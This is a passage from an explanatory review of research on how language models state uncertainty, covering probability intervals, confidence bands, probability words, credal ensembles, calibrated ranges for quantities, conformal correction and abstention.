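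Yang and colleagues start from two kinds of doubt that a single number mixes together. First-order uncertainty remains even when a model knows all the facts. For example, England and Wales jointly hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, so "Which country hosted it?" has more than one defensible answer, and a fully informed model would still be unsure which one the examiner wanted. Second-order uncertainty is doubt about the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could remove.

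### Four ways of asking

Yang and colleagues measured first-order uncertainty with a betting prompt. The model gives the highest price it would pay for a bet that returns $1 if a given answer is right, and its prices for all the answers must add up to $1. The researchers compute the entropy of the prices, −Σ p log p. The entropy is zero if one answer is priced at $1 and highest if all the answers have the same price.

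They tried three prompts for second-order uncertainty:

- The interval prompt asks for two numbers per answer, the smallest probability the model considers plausible and the largest it considers defensible. The lower probabilities must not add up to more than 1.
- The credal prompt asks for one exact probability per answer. The researchers repeat it with different random seeds, or give it to different models, and take the lowest and highest replies as the interval.
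- The possibility prompt asks how plausible each answer is from 0 to 1, and how plausible it is that some unlisted answer is right. These scores don't have to add up to 1, so a model can rate "none of these" highly without lowering the rest.

If a question has no listed options, the model first writes its own list of candidates.

When a model reports prices or intervals, a program checks the numbers and repeats the request until they pass. Prices must be non-negative and add up to 1. For intervals, the program checks only the sum of the lower probabilities, because the researchers' overall score doesn't use the upper ones. Numbers can pass without being accurate, since a model could pass by giving every answer an interval of 0 to 1.

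The score for a whole question is meant to capture the largest gap between upper and lower probability over every possible set of answers. Ten options make 1,024 sets, so the researchers use a simpler quantity that the largest gap can't exceed:

imprecision = 1 − (sum of the lower probabilities)

If the lower probabilities are 0.5 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.1 for Melbourne, they add up to 0.8. The imprecision is the remaining 0.2, which the model has not assigned to any one city.

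With this shortcut, an incomplete list can look like imprecision. Suppose a model gives exactly 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 to the cities it lists, and assigns the remaining 20% to the capital being a city not on the list. The report is precise, but the score is still 0.2. For doubt about one particular answer, Yang and colleagues use the width of that answer's interval, which avoids this problem.

### An experiment with shifted letters

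Yang and colleagues built a task in which they controlled both kinds of uncertainty, because the amount of uncertainty in real questions isn't known. GPT-5 mini saw pairs of letter strings and had to work out the rule that turned the first into the second. The rule moved each letter 13 places along the alphabet and then moved the last letter to the front, so APPLE became RNCCY. The researchers also changed each output letter to lower case with some probability, which made several versions of an answer legitimate. Giving the model more examples made the rule easier to learn. They tested each number of examples 25 times, using five sets of examples and five random seeds.

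When the researchers used 80 examples and increased the noise, the uncertainty in the model's single number rose roughly in step with the noise, as did the entropy of its betting prices. The interval and credal scores barely changed, and the possibility score was somewhat sensitive. The researchers then fixed the noise at 0.25 and varied the number of examples. With more examples, errors became rarer and the intervals narrowed accordingly, but the uncertainty in the single number remained too high.

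This is the paper's best evidence that an interval's width can carry information that a single number lacks. But the single number may look worse than it is, because the grading ignored capitalization. At a noise level of 0.25, a four-letter answer is all capitals only 0.75⁴ = 32% of the time. A model that treated capitalization as part of the answer would be right to state about 32%, no matter how many examples it had seen.

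In another test on the same task, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano each assigned exact probabilities to a shared list of answers. The width of the interval between the lowest and highest of the three probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than their average did.

### Results on ordinary questions

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro five times on 200 questions from each of three sets. MMLU-Pro is the multiple-choice exam from earlier sections. MAQA and AmbigQA contain open-ended questions, and for this comparison the researchers kept only those with one right answer. The table shows the AUROC of six kinds of report. "Top four" means the model listed its four best answers with a probability for each, and the researchers used only the first probability.

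| Report | GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, MAQA | GPT-5, AmbigQA | Gemini, MMLU-Pro | Gemini, MAQA | Gemini, AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | 0.859 | 0.758 | 0.776 | 0.733 | 0.689 | 0.669 |
| Single number after reasoning | 0.855 | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.683 | 0.643 | 0.609 |
| Top four | 0.873 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.765 | 0.703 | 0.670 |
| Interval | 0.862 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.730 | 0.713 |
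| Credal, five runs | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.747 | 0.698 | 0.598 |
| Possibility | 0.874 | 0.723 | 0.743 | 0.786 | 0.681 | 0.678 |

Intervals had the best average rank of all the methods in the study, including several that rely on repeated sampling. Average rank doesn't show the size of the differences, which varied by model. With GPT-5, intervals gained 0.003 on MMLU-Pro and 0.013 on MAQA over a single number, and lost 0.004 on AmbigQA. With Gemini, they gained 0.053, 0.041 and 0.044 on the same three datasets.

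The gains with Gemini are probably real, since all three sets show them, but their size is uncertain. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini's AUROC had a standard deviation across repeats of 0.029 for intervals and 0.022 for single numbers. If the repeats reused the same 200 questions, these figures don't include the variation from the choice of questions. With 30 wrong answers among 200, that variation alone would give an AUROC near 0.75 a standard error of about 0.05, although comparing two ways of reporting confidence on the same questions cancels some of it.

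Betting prices did best at a different task, distinguishing questions with several right answers from questions with one. They outperformed a prompt that asked how likely the question was to be ambiguous. Yang and colleagues also compared the prices with a benchmark based on how often each answer appears alongside its question in a large body of text. Ranking questions by the entropy of their prices matched the benchmark's order for 73% of question pairs, compared with 66% for a standard entropy measure.

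On the full AmbigQA set, where a model could be unsure for either reason, the researchers multiplied the price score by one of the second-order scores. The product separated right answers from wrong ones better than the existing methods. However, each question had only one accepted reference answer, so some of the answers marked wrong were defensible.

### Whether imprecision explains the gain

The interval prompt requires the model to give a range of probabilities and to consider every candidate answer, while the single-number prompt requires neither. Considering the alternatives could improve the ranking by itself, because a model that has just rated Sydney as the capital of Australia may lower its confidence in Canberra.

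The top-four prompt gives some idea of how much considering alternatives matters, because it makes the model consider them but asks for exact probabilities instead of intervals. With GPT-5, it did as well as intervals on average, and better on MMLU-Pro (0.873 against 0.862). With Gemini, it raised the average AUROC by 0.016 over a single number, about a third of the 0.046 gain from intervals. Considering alternatives may therefore explain all of GPT-5's small gain and part of Gemini's.

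The rest of Gemini's gain may not come from imprecision either, because on MMLU-Pro the interval prompt covers all ten options and the top-four prompt covers only four. A better control would be to ask the model for one exact probability for every candidate and rank the chosen answers by their probabilities. Yang and colleagues already had such probabilities from both the betting and credal prompts, but their main comparison doesn't rank answers by them.

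The interval results rank answers by width alone, so an answer at 10–15% would count as more trustworthy than one at 80–95%. Ranking by width still works in practice because a model usually picks an answer it rates highly, and an interval close to 100% has little room to be wide. If a model gives 96–99% to answers it is sure of and 55–80% to the others, the widths rank them as the midpoints would. Comparing widths with midpoints on the same replies would show whether width adds information. The letter experiment suggests that it sometimes does, because the width stayed flat while the single number changed.

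The credal method beat written intervals on all three sets with GPT-5 but lost on all three with Gemini. Its interval is the spread of five exact replies from one model, so a narrow interval may reflect consistent answers rather than good evidence.

### What the tests leave open

Yang and colleagues did not test whether rewording the request changes the endpoints. Their five repeats show how much AUROC varies, but AUROC can be steady while individual endpoints move. An interval of 75% to 90% could help the company that publishes answers at 0.8 or above, because it would show that the model's confidence range includes values on both sides of the cut-off. If another wording produced 81% to 92%, the company would not get that warning.

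They also did not test whether the intervals contain the true frequencies. The letter task is especially suited to this test because the experimenter sets the noise and can calculate how often each version of an answer should occur.

The researchers also acknowledge that the method assumes what a model writes about its uncertainty is roughly rational, and that it can't detect ambiguity if the model doesn't generate the other possible answers.

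### Why choices match the highest lower probability

An interval might also help explain which answer a model picks. Yang and colleagues asked models questions from AmbigQA and checked whether each answer was the candidate with the highest lower probability, the highest upper probability, the highest exact probability or the highest average probability across several clarified versions of the question. The models most often picked the candidate with the highest lower probability.

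Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models choose cautiously, in line with a standard rule for imprecise probabilities. A simpler explanation is that the prompt makes lower probabilities better at singling out one answer. They can't add up to more than 1, so at most one can exceed 0.5, whereas a model can give several candidates an upper probability of 0.9. A model might also choose its answer first and then give it the highest lower probability, so the interval would reflect the choice rather than guide it. Researchers could help distinguish these explanations by changing the evidence for one candidate and checking whether its lower probability and the choice change together.

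### Named bands

A band is an interval that the experimenter fixes in advance. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave models ten bands to choose from, ranging from "Almost no chance (0–0.1)" to "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". Every band is ten points wide, so choosing one amounts to giving a rounded probability, and a model can't use the width to show how unsure it is of that probability.

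Rounding this coarsely loses very little accuracy. If a model's number is correct, replacing it with the middle of its band moves it by at most five points, which adds at most 0.0025 to the expected Brier score. But rounding doesn't reliably make reports more stable. The five Canberra numbers, 0.72, 0.78, 0.81, 0.85 and 0.90, would become 0.75, 0.75, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.95, if 0.90 counts towards the top band. Their standard deviation would rise from 0.06 to about 0.075, and the first two would still fall below the 0.8 cut-off.

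Yoon and colleagues used the bands to compare six reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, with versions that don't. In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on ECE, Brier score and AUROC alike. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B put more than 80% of its answers in the top two bands and had an ECE of 0.129. A reasoning model built on it, R1-Distill-Qwen, spread its answers more widely across the bands and had an ECE of 0.042, with nearly the same accuracy. AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782, so the improvement was mostly in calibration. Even this model rarely stated confidence below 55%.

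The number of bands a model uses is a poor guide to how informative its reports are. Yoon and colleagues removed phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" from R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning before asking for its confidence. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always chose the 65% or 95% band. Its ECE got worse, from 0.042 to 0.109, but its AUROC improved from 0.782 to 0.837, because the answers at 95% were generally right and those at 65% were generally wrong.

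Two bands can also make a model look better at judging its own answers than it is. On multiple-choice exams, the models without reasoning tended to state 95% if the answer they had worked out was among the options. If it was missing, they tended to choose the nearest option and state 85%. The missing answer was a sign that they had made a mistake, and they wouldn't get that sign on an open-ended question.

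Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with descriptive labels alone and with a number the model wrote directly. The reasoning models stayed ahead in both cases, so their advantage doesn't depend on the bands. But the comparison is between kinds of model, so it doesn't establish that a given model reports better in bands than in numbers.

### Probability words

Words such as "likely" and "possible" are coarser still, and the reader has to supply the numbers. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared how older models and 123 surveyed people interpreted 17 such expressions. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of them, and GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4's median for "likely" was 15 points away from people's, although the two agreed on "almost certain" and "about even".

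*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* repeats the exercise with 11 expressions and 19 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models ranked the words in the same order as people did, and agreed with people on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among models and 37% among people. So if a model writes "side effects are unlikely", a patient will tend to infer a smaller risk than the number the model gives that word.

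The same study measured how far a number shifts when a model turns it into a word and back. The researchers gave each model a number from 0 to 100 and asked for a word that described it. In a separate request, they asked the model what number the word stood for. A model that always replied 50 would be off by 25 points on average.

| Model | Average error after the round trip | Different numbers that came back |
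|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.0 points | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 points | 8 |

Some of this error is unavoidable with a small vocabulary. Even if a model used nine evenly spread values perfectly, its average error would be 2.8 points, more than half of GPT-5.4's error. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the unavoidable part is only 1.8 of 15 points, so most of its error comes from reading words differently from how it writes them. GPT-5.4 chose nearly the same word each time it saw the same number, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 used about three different words in five attempts.

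Asking for an explanation usually made the probability a model assigned to a word more consistent, but it also increased the differences between models. For the word "impossible", however, it made GPT-5.4 nano's answers much less consistent. The model defaulted to 50% in some replies, and in at least one it reversed the scale and wrote 90%.

Unlike these tests, *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models write "very likely" when they are more likely to be right. The models included such words in their answers, and the study scored the words using the numbers that people attach to 115 expressions. These scores ranked right answers above wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school arithmetic, the AUROC was 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

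Duan and colleagues then fitted a new number to each word, choosing the numbers that best predicted whether GPT-4o's answers were right. This raised the AUROC on arithmetic to about 0.6. On the science questions in SciQ, the fitted numbers for some expressions were far from people's.

| Expression | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers | People's reading |
|---|---|---|
| "sure" | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| "almost certain" | 0.68 | 0.92 |
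| "very likely" | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| "likely" | 0.00 | 0.66 |

Duan and colleagues present these as differences in what the words mean to models and to people, but the fitted numbers depend on how often the answers were right. If GPT-4o takes "very likely" to mean 85% but is overconfident when it uses the phrase, the fitted number will still be low. This can explain why GPT-4o's "very likely" looks much weaker than people's here, while the 19 models read most words as stronger than people do. The value of 0 for "likely" is also hard to believe and probably rests on very few answers.

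A company that wants to use such words can work out what probability each one stands for on its own questions, as it could with stated confidence. A reader who sees only one reply has no table for converting the words into probabilities.

### Intervals that the model does not write

Researchers can also compute an interval without asking the model for one. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, trained five variants each of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each variant has its own adapter, a small add-on to the shared original network, and the researchers trained the adapters with different settings and samples of the data. An answer's interval runs from the lowest to the highest token probability that the five variants give it.

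The system commits to an answer only if its lower probability is above the upper probability of every other answer. If A's probability is 62–80% and B's is 10–30%, it commits to A. If A's is 40–80% and B's is 10–55%, some variant may give B a higher probability than A, so the system returns both. The system can commit without high confidence, since a lower probability of 51% for A means that every variant gives A more than half of the probability and no other answer can reach half in any of them.

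On two multiple-choice exams, the systems committed to an answer on 73–91% of questions, and 89–98% of those answers were right. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Manchingal and colleagues also checked the intervals against results. They sorted the answers into 30 bins by confidence, and the observed accuracy fell within the interval in 24. Most of the other six were among the most confident bins, where the variants agreed slightly too often.

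For Gemma, averaging the five variants into a single probability worked about as well as using intervals. When each method was used to answer only the 80% of questions it ranked highest, accuracy on OpenBookQA was 99.8% with intervals and 99.5% with the average. On TriviaQA with a supporting passage, it was 91.5% with intervals and 92.0% with the average. The intervals' advantage over the average reached about eight points for Llama on ARC-Challenge and for Qwen on CoQA.

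For Gemma, the intervals had a clearer advantage in detecting bad evidence. When the researchers replaced the TriviaQA passages with unrelated ones, the lower probability separated the altered questions from the originals with an AUROC of 0.882, compared with 0.723 for the best score from the averaged variants. For Qwen, however, disagreement among the averaged variants detected altered evidence better than the lower probability did.

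Unlike the intervals a model writes, these intervals don't involve a request for confidence, so the wording of such a request can't move the endpoints. Rewording the question still can, and the endpoints also depend on which variants the researchers train. Adding a sixth variant can widen an interval but never narrow it, so widths are comparable only between systems with the same number of variants. The method also requires access to the network, so outside users of closed models can't use it.

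Evaluators can also compute an interval for a model's overall reliability. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without a failure. Its framework, HIP-LLM, combines test results from narrow subjects into estimates for broader ones, weighted by the mix of tasks expected in use. It starts from a set of prior beliefs instead of a single one, so the resulting interval reflects both the choice of prior and the data.

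A simple version of the idea adds two imaginary questions to the real test, counting both as wrong for the lower end of the interval and both as right for the upper end. A model that gets 9 of 10 questions right then has an interval of 9/12 to 11/12, or 75% to 92%. With 90 of 100 right, the interval is 88% to 90%. If the true success rate is within that second interval and the tasks are independent, the chance of succeeding at ten tasks in a row is between about 29% and 36%.

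This interval narrows as test results accumulate, and its width has a definite cause. It is hard to establish what causes the width of an interval that a model writes. But this interval describes the model's record on a kind of task, so every answer of that kind gets the same one. It can help a company decide whether to use the model for trivia, but not whether to send a particular answer, such as "Canberra", to the checker.

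## Ranges for quantities: how often they are right and how wide they are

A model can also give a range for an unknown quantity, such as "200 to 300 kilometres, with 90% confidence" for the distance from Canberra to Sydney. This range is easier to check than a probability interval, because the true distance is either inside it or not.

A single 90% range that misses the true value is little evidence of overconfidence, since one in ten should miss. But if a model gives 90% ranges for several hundred questions and only 60% of the ranges contain the true value, the model is clearly overconfident.

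### Coverage, width and the interval score

Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true value, and width is the upper end minus the lower end. Coverage alone is easy to fake, because a model could reach exactly 90% by answering "zero to a trillion kilometres" nine times and "one to two millimetres" the tenth time.

The interval score, which the statistician Robert Winkler published in 1972, combines the two. It adds a penalty for misses to the width:

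score = (U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearer end, if the truth is outside)

L and U are the ends of the range, and α is the share of misses the stated level allows. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the true value falls outside the range adds 20 to the score. Lower scores are better.

| Range | Score if the truth is 25 | Score if the truth is 35 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 20 + 20 × 5 = 120 |
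| 0 to 60 | 60 | 60 |

The narrow range scores better than the wide one unless it misses by more than two units. *FinBench* (2026), a test of financial forecasting, describes the score as penalising both ranges that are too wide ("cowardice") and narrow ranges that miss ("recklessness").

The score also rewards honesty. Raising the upper end by one unit adds 1 to the width but takes 20 off the penalty whenever the truth is above the new end, so it improves the expected score as long as the chance of that is more than 1 in 20. The same applies to lowering the lower end. The best range therefore leaves a 5% chance on each side and contains the truth 90% of the time. No known score reliably rewards honesty for probability intervals.

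### Order-of-magnitude questions

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested ranges on FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from a school science contest. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, and the answer is about 10¹³. Since the answers are powers of ten, the model gives its range of plausible answers as a lowest and a highest exponent. The researchers used 500 questions for testing and another 500 for fitting corrections.

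The researchers tested three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a version of Grok. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the truth about 65% of the time. Coverage stayed roughly the same whether the researchers asked for 90% or 99.8% ranges. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. "Corrected" ranges are written ranges that the researchers widened using the other 500 questions, as explained below.

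| Stated level | Coverage, written ranges | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, written | Score, token probabilities | Score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because the penalty for each power of ten by which a range misses rises from 20 at a stated level of 90% to 200 at 99%. This increase accounts for most of the rise in the written ranges' score.

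To build ranges from token probabilities, the researchers had the model answer with a single exponent and recorded the probability of each candidate. They added exponents, most probable first, until the total probability passed the stated level, then used the lowest and highest as the ends of the range. This brought coverage much closer to the stated level, so the network contains information about the model's uncertainty that the written ranges leave out. But at the 90% level the score got worse, probably because one outlying exponent can widen the whole range. The researchers couldn't run the same test on Claude and Grok, which didn't expose enough token probabilities.

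The contest's answers are also approximations, so some misses may be errors in the answer key. These errors matter most at the 99% level, where even a perfect estimator would look overconfident if 3% of the key were wrong. But they can't plausibly explain a shortfall of more than 30 points.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that each answer from a model reflects only part of its uncertainty. If that part contains 65% of the probability, a "99%" range covers 99% of the part, or 64% of the whole, and a "90%" range covers 59% of the whole. This fits the flat coverage in the table fairly well.

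The hypothesis also predicts that ranges will be unstable. If the slice is in a different place each time, the lower end of a 99% range could fall anywhere from the bottom of the full distribution to about its 35th percentile. Epstein and colleagues prove that, under this hypothesis, one could recover the right range by asking many times and taking a low percentile of the lower ends and a high percentile of the upper ends. A model that always reported the middle 65% of its distribution would have similar coverage, but its ranges would hardly change. Repeating the questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

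### Whether newer models do better

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested eleven models by having them give 90% ranges for 1,000 forecasting questions, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search a collection of earlier news articles. Every model's ranges contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Within the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families, newer models generally did better than older ones, so the shortfall from 90% seems to be narrowing on this kind of question.

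Models tended to give wider ranges when their midpoints were further from the truth, so the widths carried some information. Most models had coverage above 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but below 65% when it was above 100,000. Models with similar coverage could still differ in the quality of their ranges. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 had nearly the same coverage (75.3% and 74.6%), but GPT-5.1 had a clearly better interval score.

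Other tests of recent models are less encouraging. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious. They calculated the answers from raw data so that the models couldn't recall published figures. Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained the correct answer 42.6% of the time, GPT-5.2's 20.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5's 9.5%. More reasoning widened the ranges without significantly improving coverage, but in Qin and Andriushchenko's test it raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%.

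The prompts' wording may explain part of the low coverage. At least one prompt asked for a "95% confidence interval", which in statistics usually describes sampling error. A survey of 50,000 people has very little sampling error, so a model could give a narrow interval for the survey's result even if it had little information about that result. Asking for a range that the model gives a 95% chance of containing the true figure would remove this ambiguity.

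*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested ranges that models calculate from data. Twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra, used code to estimate effects from tables of data, such as how much irrigation increases soil erosion. The researchers had simulated the data, so they knew the true effects.

| Test | Stated level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues, orders of magnitude | 99% | about 65% on average |
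| Qin and Andriushchenko, forecasts | 90% | 61.5% (DeepSeek V3.2) to 79.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Hobor and colleagues, population statistics | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Leban and colleagues, effects estimated from data | 95% | 39% overall, 46% for GPT-6 Astra |

Leban and colleagues found that in 72% of misses, the model's best estimate was close to the truth but its range was too narrow. Half of those ranges would have needed to be at least 2.7 times as wide to include the true value. Ranges included the true value 79% of the time when the models could observe the variables directly, and 29% when they had to reconstruct the variables from very noisy measurements. The models mostly used standard formulas for sampling error, which can leave out errors from the reconstruction.

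The questions in the four tests differ too much for the figures to show a trend. But even the newest models tested give ranges that are too narrow, and the kind of question seems to matter more than the model's age.

### Fixing the width and asking for the probability

Researchers can also set the width of the range and ask the model how likely the range is to contain the true value. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told eleven models a person's sex and minimum age and asked them to guess the person's age at death. The models also stated the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess, so the researchers could check each stated probability against it.

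For guesses within one year, the models stated an average probability of 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The stated probability therefore rose as the range widened, but less than the actual probability did. The small models in FermiEval had a similar problem, hardly widening their ranges when the researchers asked for more confidence.

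Reasoning models were much better calibrated than the others, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150. Claude Haiku 3 stated about 80% confidence on average, almost regardless of the range's width. The reasoning models' result may not extend to other subjects, because life expectancy is unusually well documented. Still, a user who needs an estimate to within a certain distance could ask for the probability that the estimate is that close, instead of a 90% range.

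### Correcting ranges with known answers

If a model's ranges are consistently too narrow, a developer can widen them using questions with known answers. The most common method, conformal prediction, makes no assumptions about why the ranges are wrong. The version that Epstein and colleagues used has four steps:

1. Collect the model's ranges for n questions with known answers.
2. For each question, measure how far the truth is outside the range. If it is inside, the distance counts as negative.
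3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest and take the one in position k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Extend both ends of every new range by that distance.

Suppose a model gives 90% ranges for 19 distances between cities. Twelve contain the true distance, and the others miss by 10, 20, 30, 50, 80, 120 and 400 kilometres. To correct later ranges, we extend both ends by the 18th smallest miss, because 0.9 × (19 + 1) = 18. Counting the twelve correct ranges as misses of zero, that is 120 kilometres, so a new range of 200 to 300 kilometres becomes 80 to 420.

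The method works because a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The new question brings the total to 20, so there is at least an 18/20, or 90%, chance that its distance is no larger than the 18th smallest of the original 19.

In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models and reduced the average interval score by 25% at the 90% level and 59% at the 99% level. But the corrected 99% ranges are probably extremely wide. GPT-4o-mini's score at that level is still 109. If 1% of its ranges missed by an average of ten powers of ten, those misses would account for only 20 points of the score, and the other 89 would be the ranges' average width in powers of ten.

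Hobor and colleagues used a version that widens each range in proportion to its original width. This suits questions on different scales and preserves any information in the widths. They measured the distance from the model's best estimate to the truth, divided it by the width of the range, and used the resulting multiplier, q, to build new ranges:

best estimate ± q × original width

They report that q was typically between 2 and 5 and conclude that ranges had to become two to five times as wide. But in this formula a q of 0.5 leaves the width unchanged, so the ranges became four to ten times as wide. For example, with a q of 3, a range of 37% to 43% around an estimate of 40% becomes 22% to 58%.

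The correction also needs at least 19 known answers to give a 95% range. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 per model and subject, but with only 15, the formula gives k = 16, and there are only 15 distances.

The guarantee applies to the average over similar questions, not to each one. If coverage is 99% for distances in Australia and 81% for distances in Mongolia, and the questions are split equally, average coverage is 90%. A user who asks only about Mongolia will get ranges that miss too often.

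The guarantee also fails when the questions change. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measured this for world models, which are programs that predict the consequences of actions. As the test cases moved further from those used to fit the correction, coverage of 95% ranges fell from 95.3% to 89.5%, 81.3% and then 70.9%. Giving more weight to the known cases that most resembled the new ones restored coverage to about 96%, but it made the ranges 23% wider and reduced the 500 known cases to the equivalent of 73. Rewording the request for a range could cause the same problem, so a company that changes its prompt should fit the correction again.

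### Ranges for the quality of a long answer

For a long answer, such as a summary or a computer program, a stated confidence of 70% could mean either that there is a 70% chance everything is right or that about 70% of the content is right. A range for a quality score is clearer. In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) tried to predict such scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the output of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, including summaries, translations, code and answers to questions.

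In one approach, the researchers trained a separate statistical program to predict a score and a 95% range from a confidence signal, either the model's stated confidence or the agreement among three of its outputs. In the other, they showed the model some scored examples and asked it to write the score and range itself.

| Source of the range | Typical error of the predicted score | Coverage of 95% ranges |
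|---|---|---|
| Agreement (best measure) | 0.14 | 79% |
| Stated confidence | 0.15 | 6% to 16% |
| Range written by the model | 0.22 to 0.23 | about 43% |

Stated confidence predicted the scores almost as well as agreement did, but the ranges built from it nearly always missed the actual score. Hsu and colleagues attribute much of the poor coverage to their use of a random forest, a program that averages many simple predictors and sets the width of the range from their spread. If stated confidence is nearly the same for every output, the predictors all give about the same score, and the range is narrow even when the outputs differ greatly in quality. Another program gave better coverage but did worse on other measures. The 6% to 16% coverage is therefore weak evidence about stated confidence, whereas the 43% comes from ranges that the model wrote itself.

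### Why people may reward ranges that are too narrow

People often prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. Yaniv and Foster reported this in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995) and explained it as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. For example, if the true value is 35, the range "10 to 30" is wrong, but it is close and seems to tell the listener more than "0 to 60".

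At the 90% level, the wide range has an interval score of 60 and the narrow one has a score of 120, where lower is better. The narrow range would win only if the penalty for each unit of distance outside it were less than 8 instead of 20, and a penalty that small corresponds to a stated level below 75%. A model trained to please someone who prefers the narrow range would do best by giving ranges that contain the true value less than 75% of the time, even when asked for 90%.

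Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their replies, so this preference could make the models' ranges narrower. The effect may be stronger when raters don't know the true value, because they can see how wide a range is but not whether it contains that value. None of the experiments above tests this explanation. Models could also have learned to give narrow ranges from human writing, since people are overconfident too, as Michael and colleagues note. Measuring coverage before and after training on human ratings would help to separate the two explanations.

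Qin and Andriushchenko suggest using a version of the interval score as the reward in training. That would remove the incentive to give narrow ranges, at least on questions with known answers.

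## Abstaining, and when it beats an interval

A model that is unsure of an answer can also decline to give one. For a company that publishes answers automatically, abstaining is the simplest protection against mistakes. But it withholds some correct answers and gives the reader less information than an interval would.

### Four replies that are easy to confuse

A model that is unsure whether Canberra is the capital of Australia could withhold the answer, say "I don't know", suspend judgment, or report "Canberra, 0% to 100%". These are different responses, though they can look the same.

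The decision to withhold an answer depends on the consequences of a mistake. A model that is 70% confident that Canberra is Australia's capital might answer in a pub quiz but withhold the answer from a printed atlas, even though its evidence is the same. "I don't know" is a claim about the model, and it is false if the model had the answer but withheld it because of a rule against discussing the subject.

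Suspending judgment is an attitude to a claim, as Bowen argued for circular sentences, and it doesn't require a wide interval. Del Rio (2022), in *Suspending Belief in Credal Accounts*, describes a large lottery with one more winning ticket than losing tickets. A ticket holder knows the ticket's chance of winning is just over 50%, but should still suspend judgment about whether it will win.

The interval [0, 1] also fails to capture suspended judgment when there is no evidence. In another of del Rio's examples, an urn contains an unknown number of marbles, each red or blue, and nobody knows how they were chosen. It seems reasonable to suspend judgment both about whether all are blue and about whether some are. But if all are blue then some are, so one should be more confident that some are blue than that all are. Reporting [0, 1] for both claims hides this difference. A credal set can preserve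 it if some of its probability functions assign "some are blue" a higher probability than "all are blue" and none assign it a lower one.

A slightly narrower interval doesn't help. Suppose suspended judgment meant an interval within 0.01% to 99.99%. One member of the credal set gives each marble an independent 50% chance of being blue, so it gives "all 14 marbles are blue" a probability of 0.006%, which is below the 0.01% limit.

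The four replies also give the reader different information. "Canberra, 0% to 100%" at least includes a city to look up, while "I don't know" doesn't.

### Giving an answer while disclaiming it

A model might also state an answer and deny believing it, as in "Canberra is the capital of Australia, but I don't believe that it is." The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that such a sentence is absurd even though both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something implies believing it, so the second half contradicts what the first half implied.

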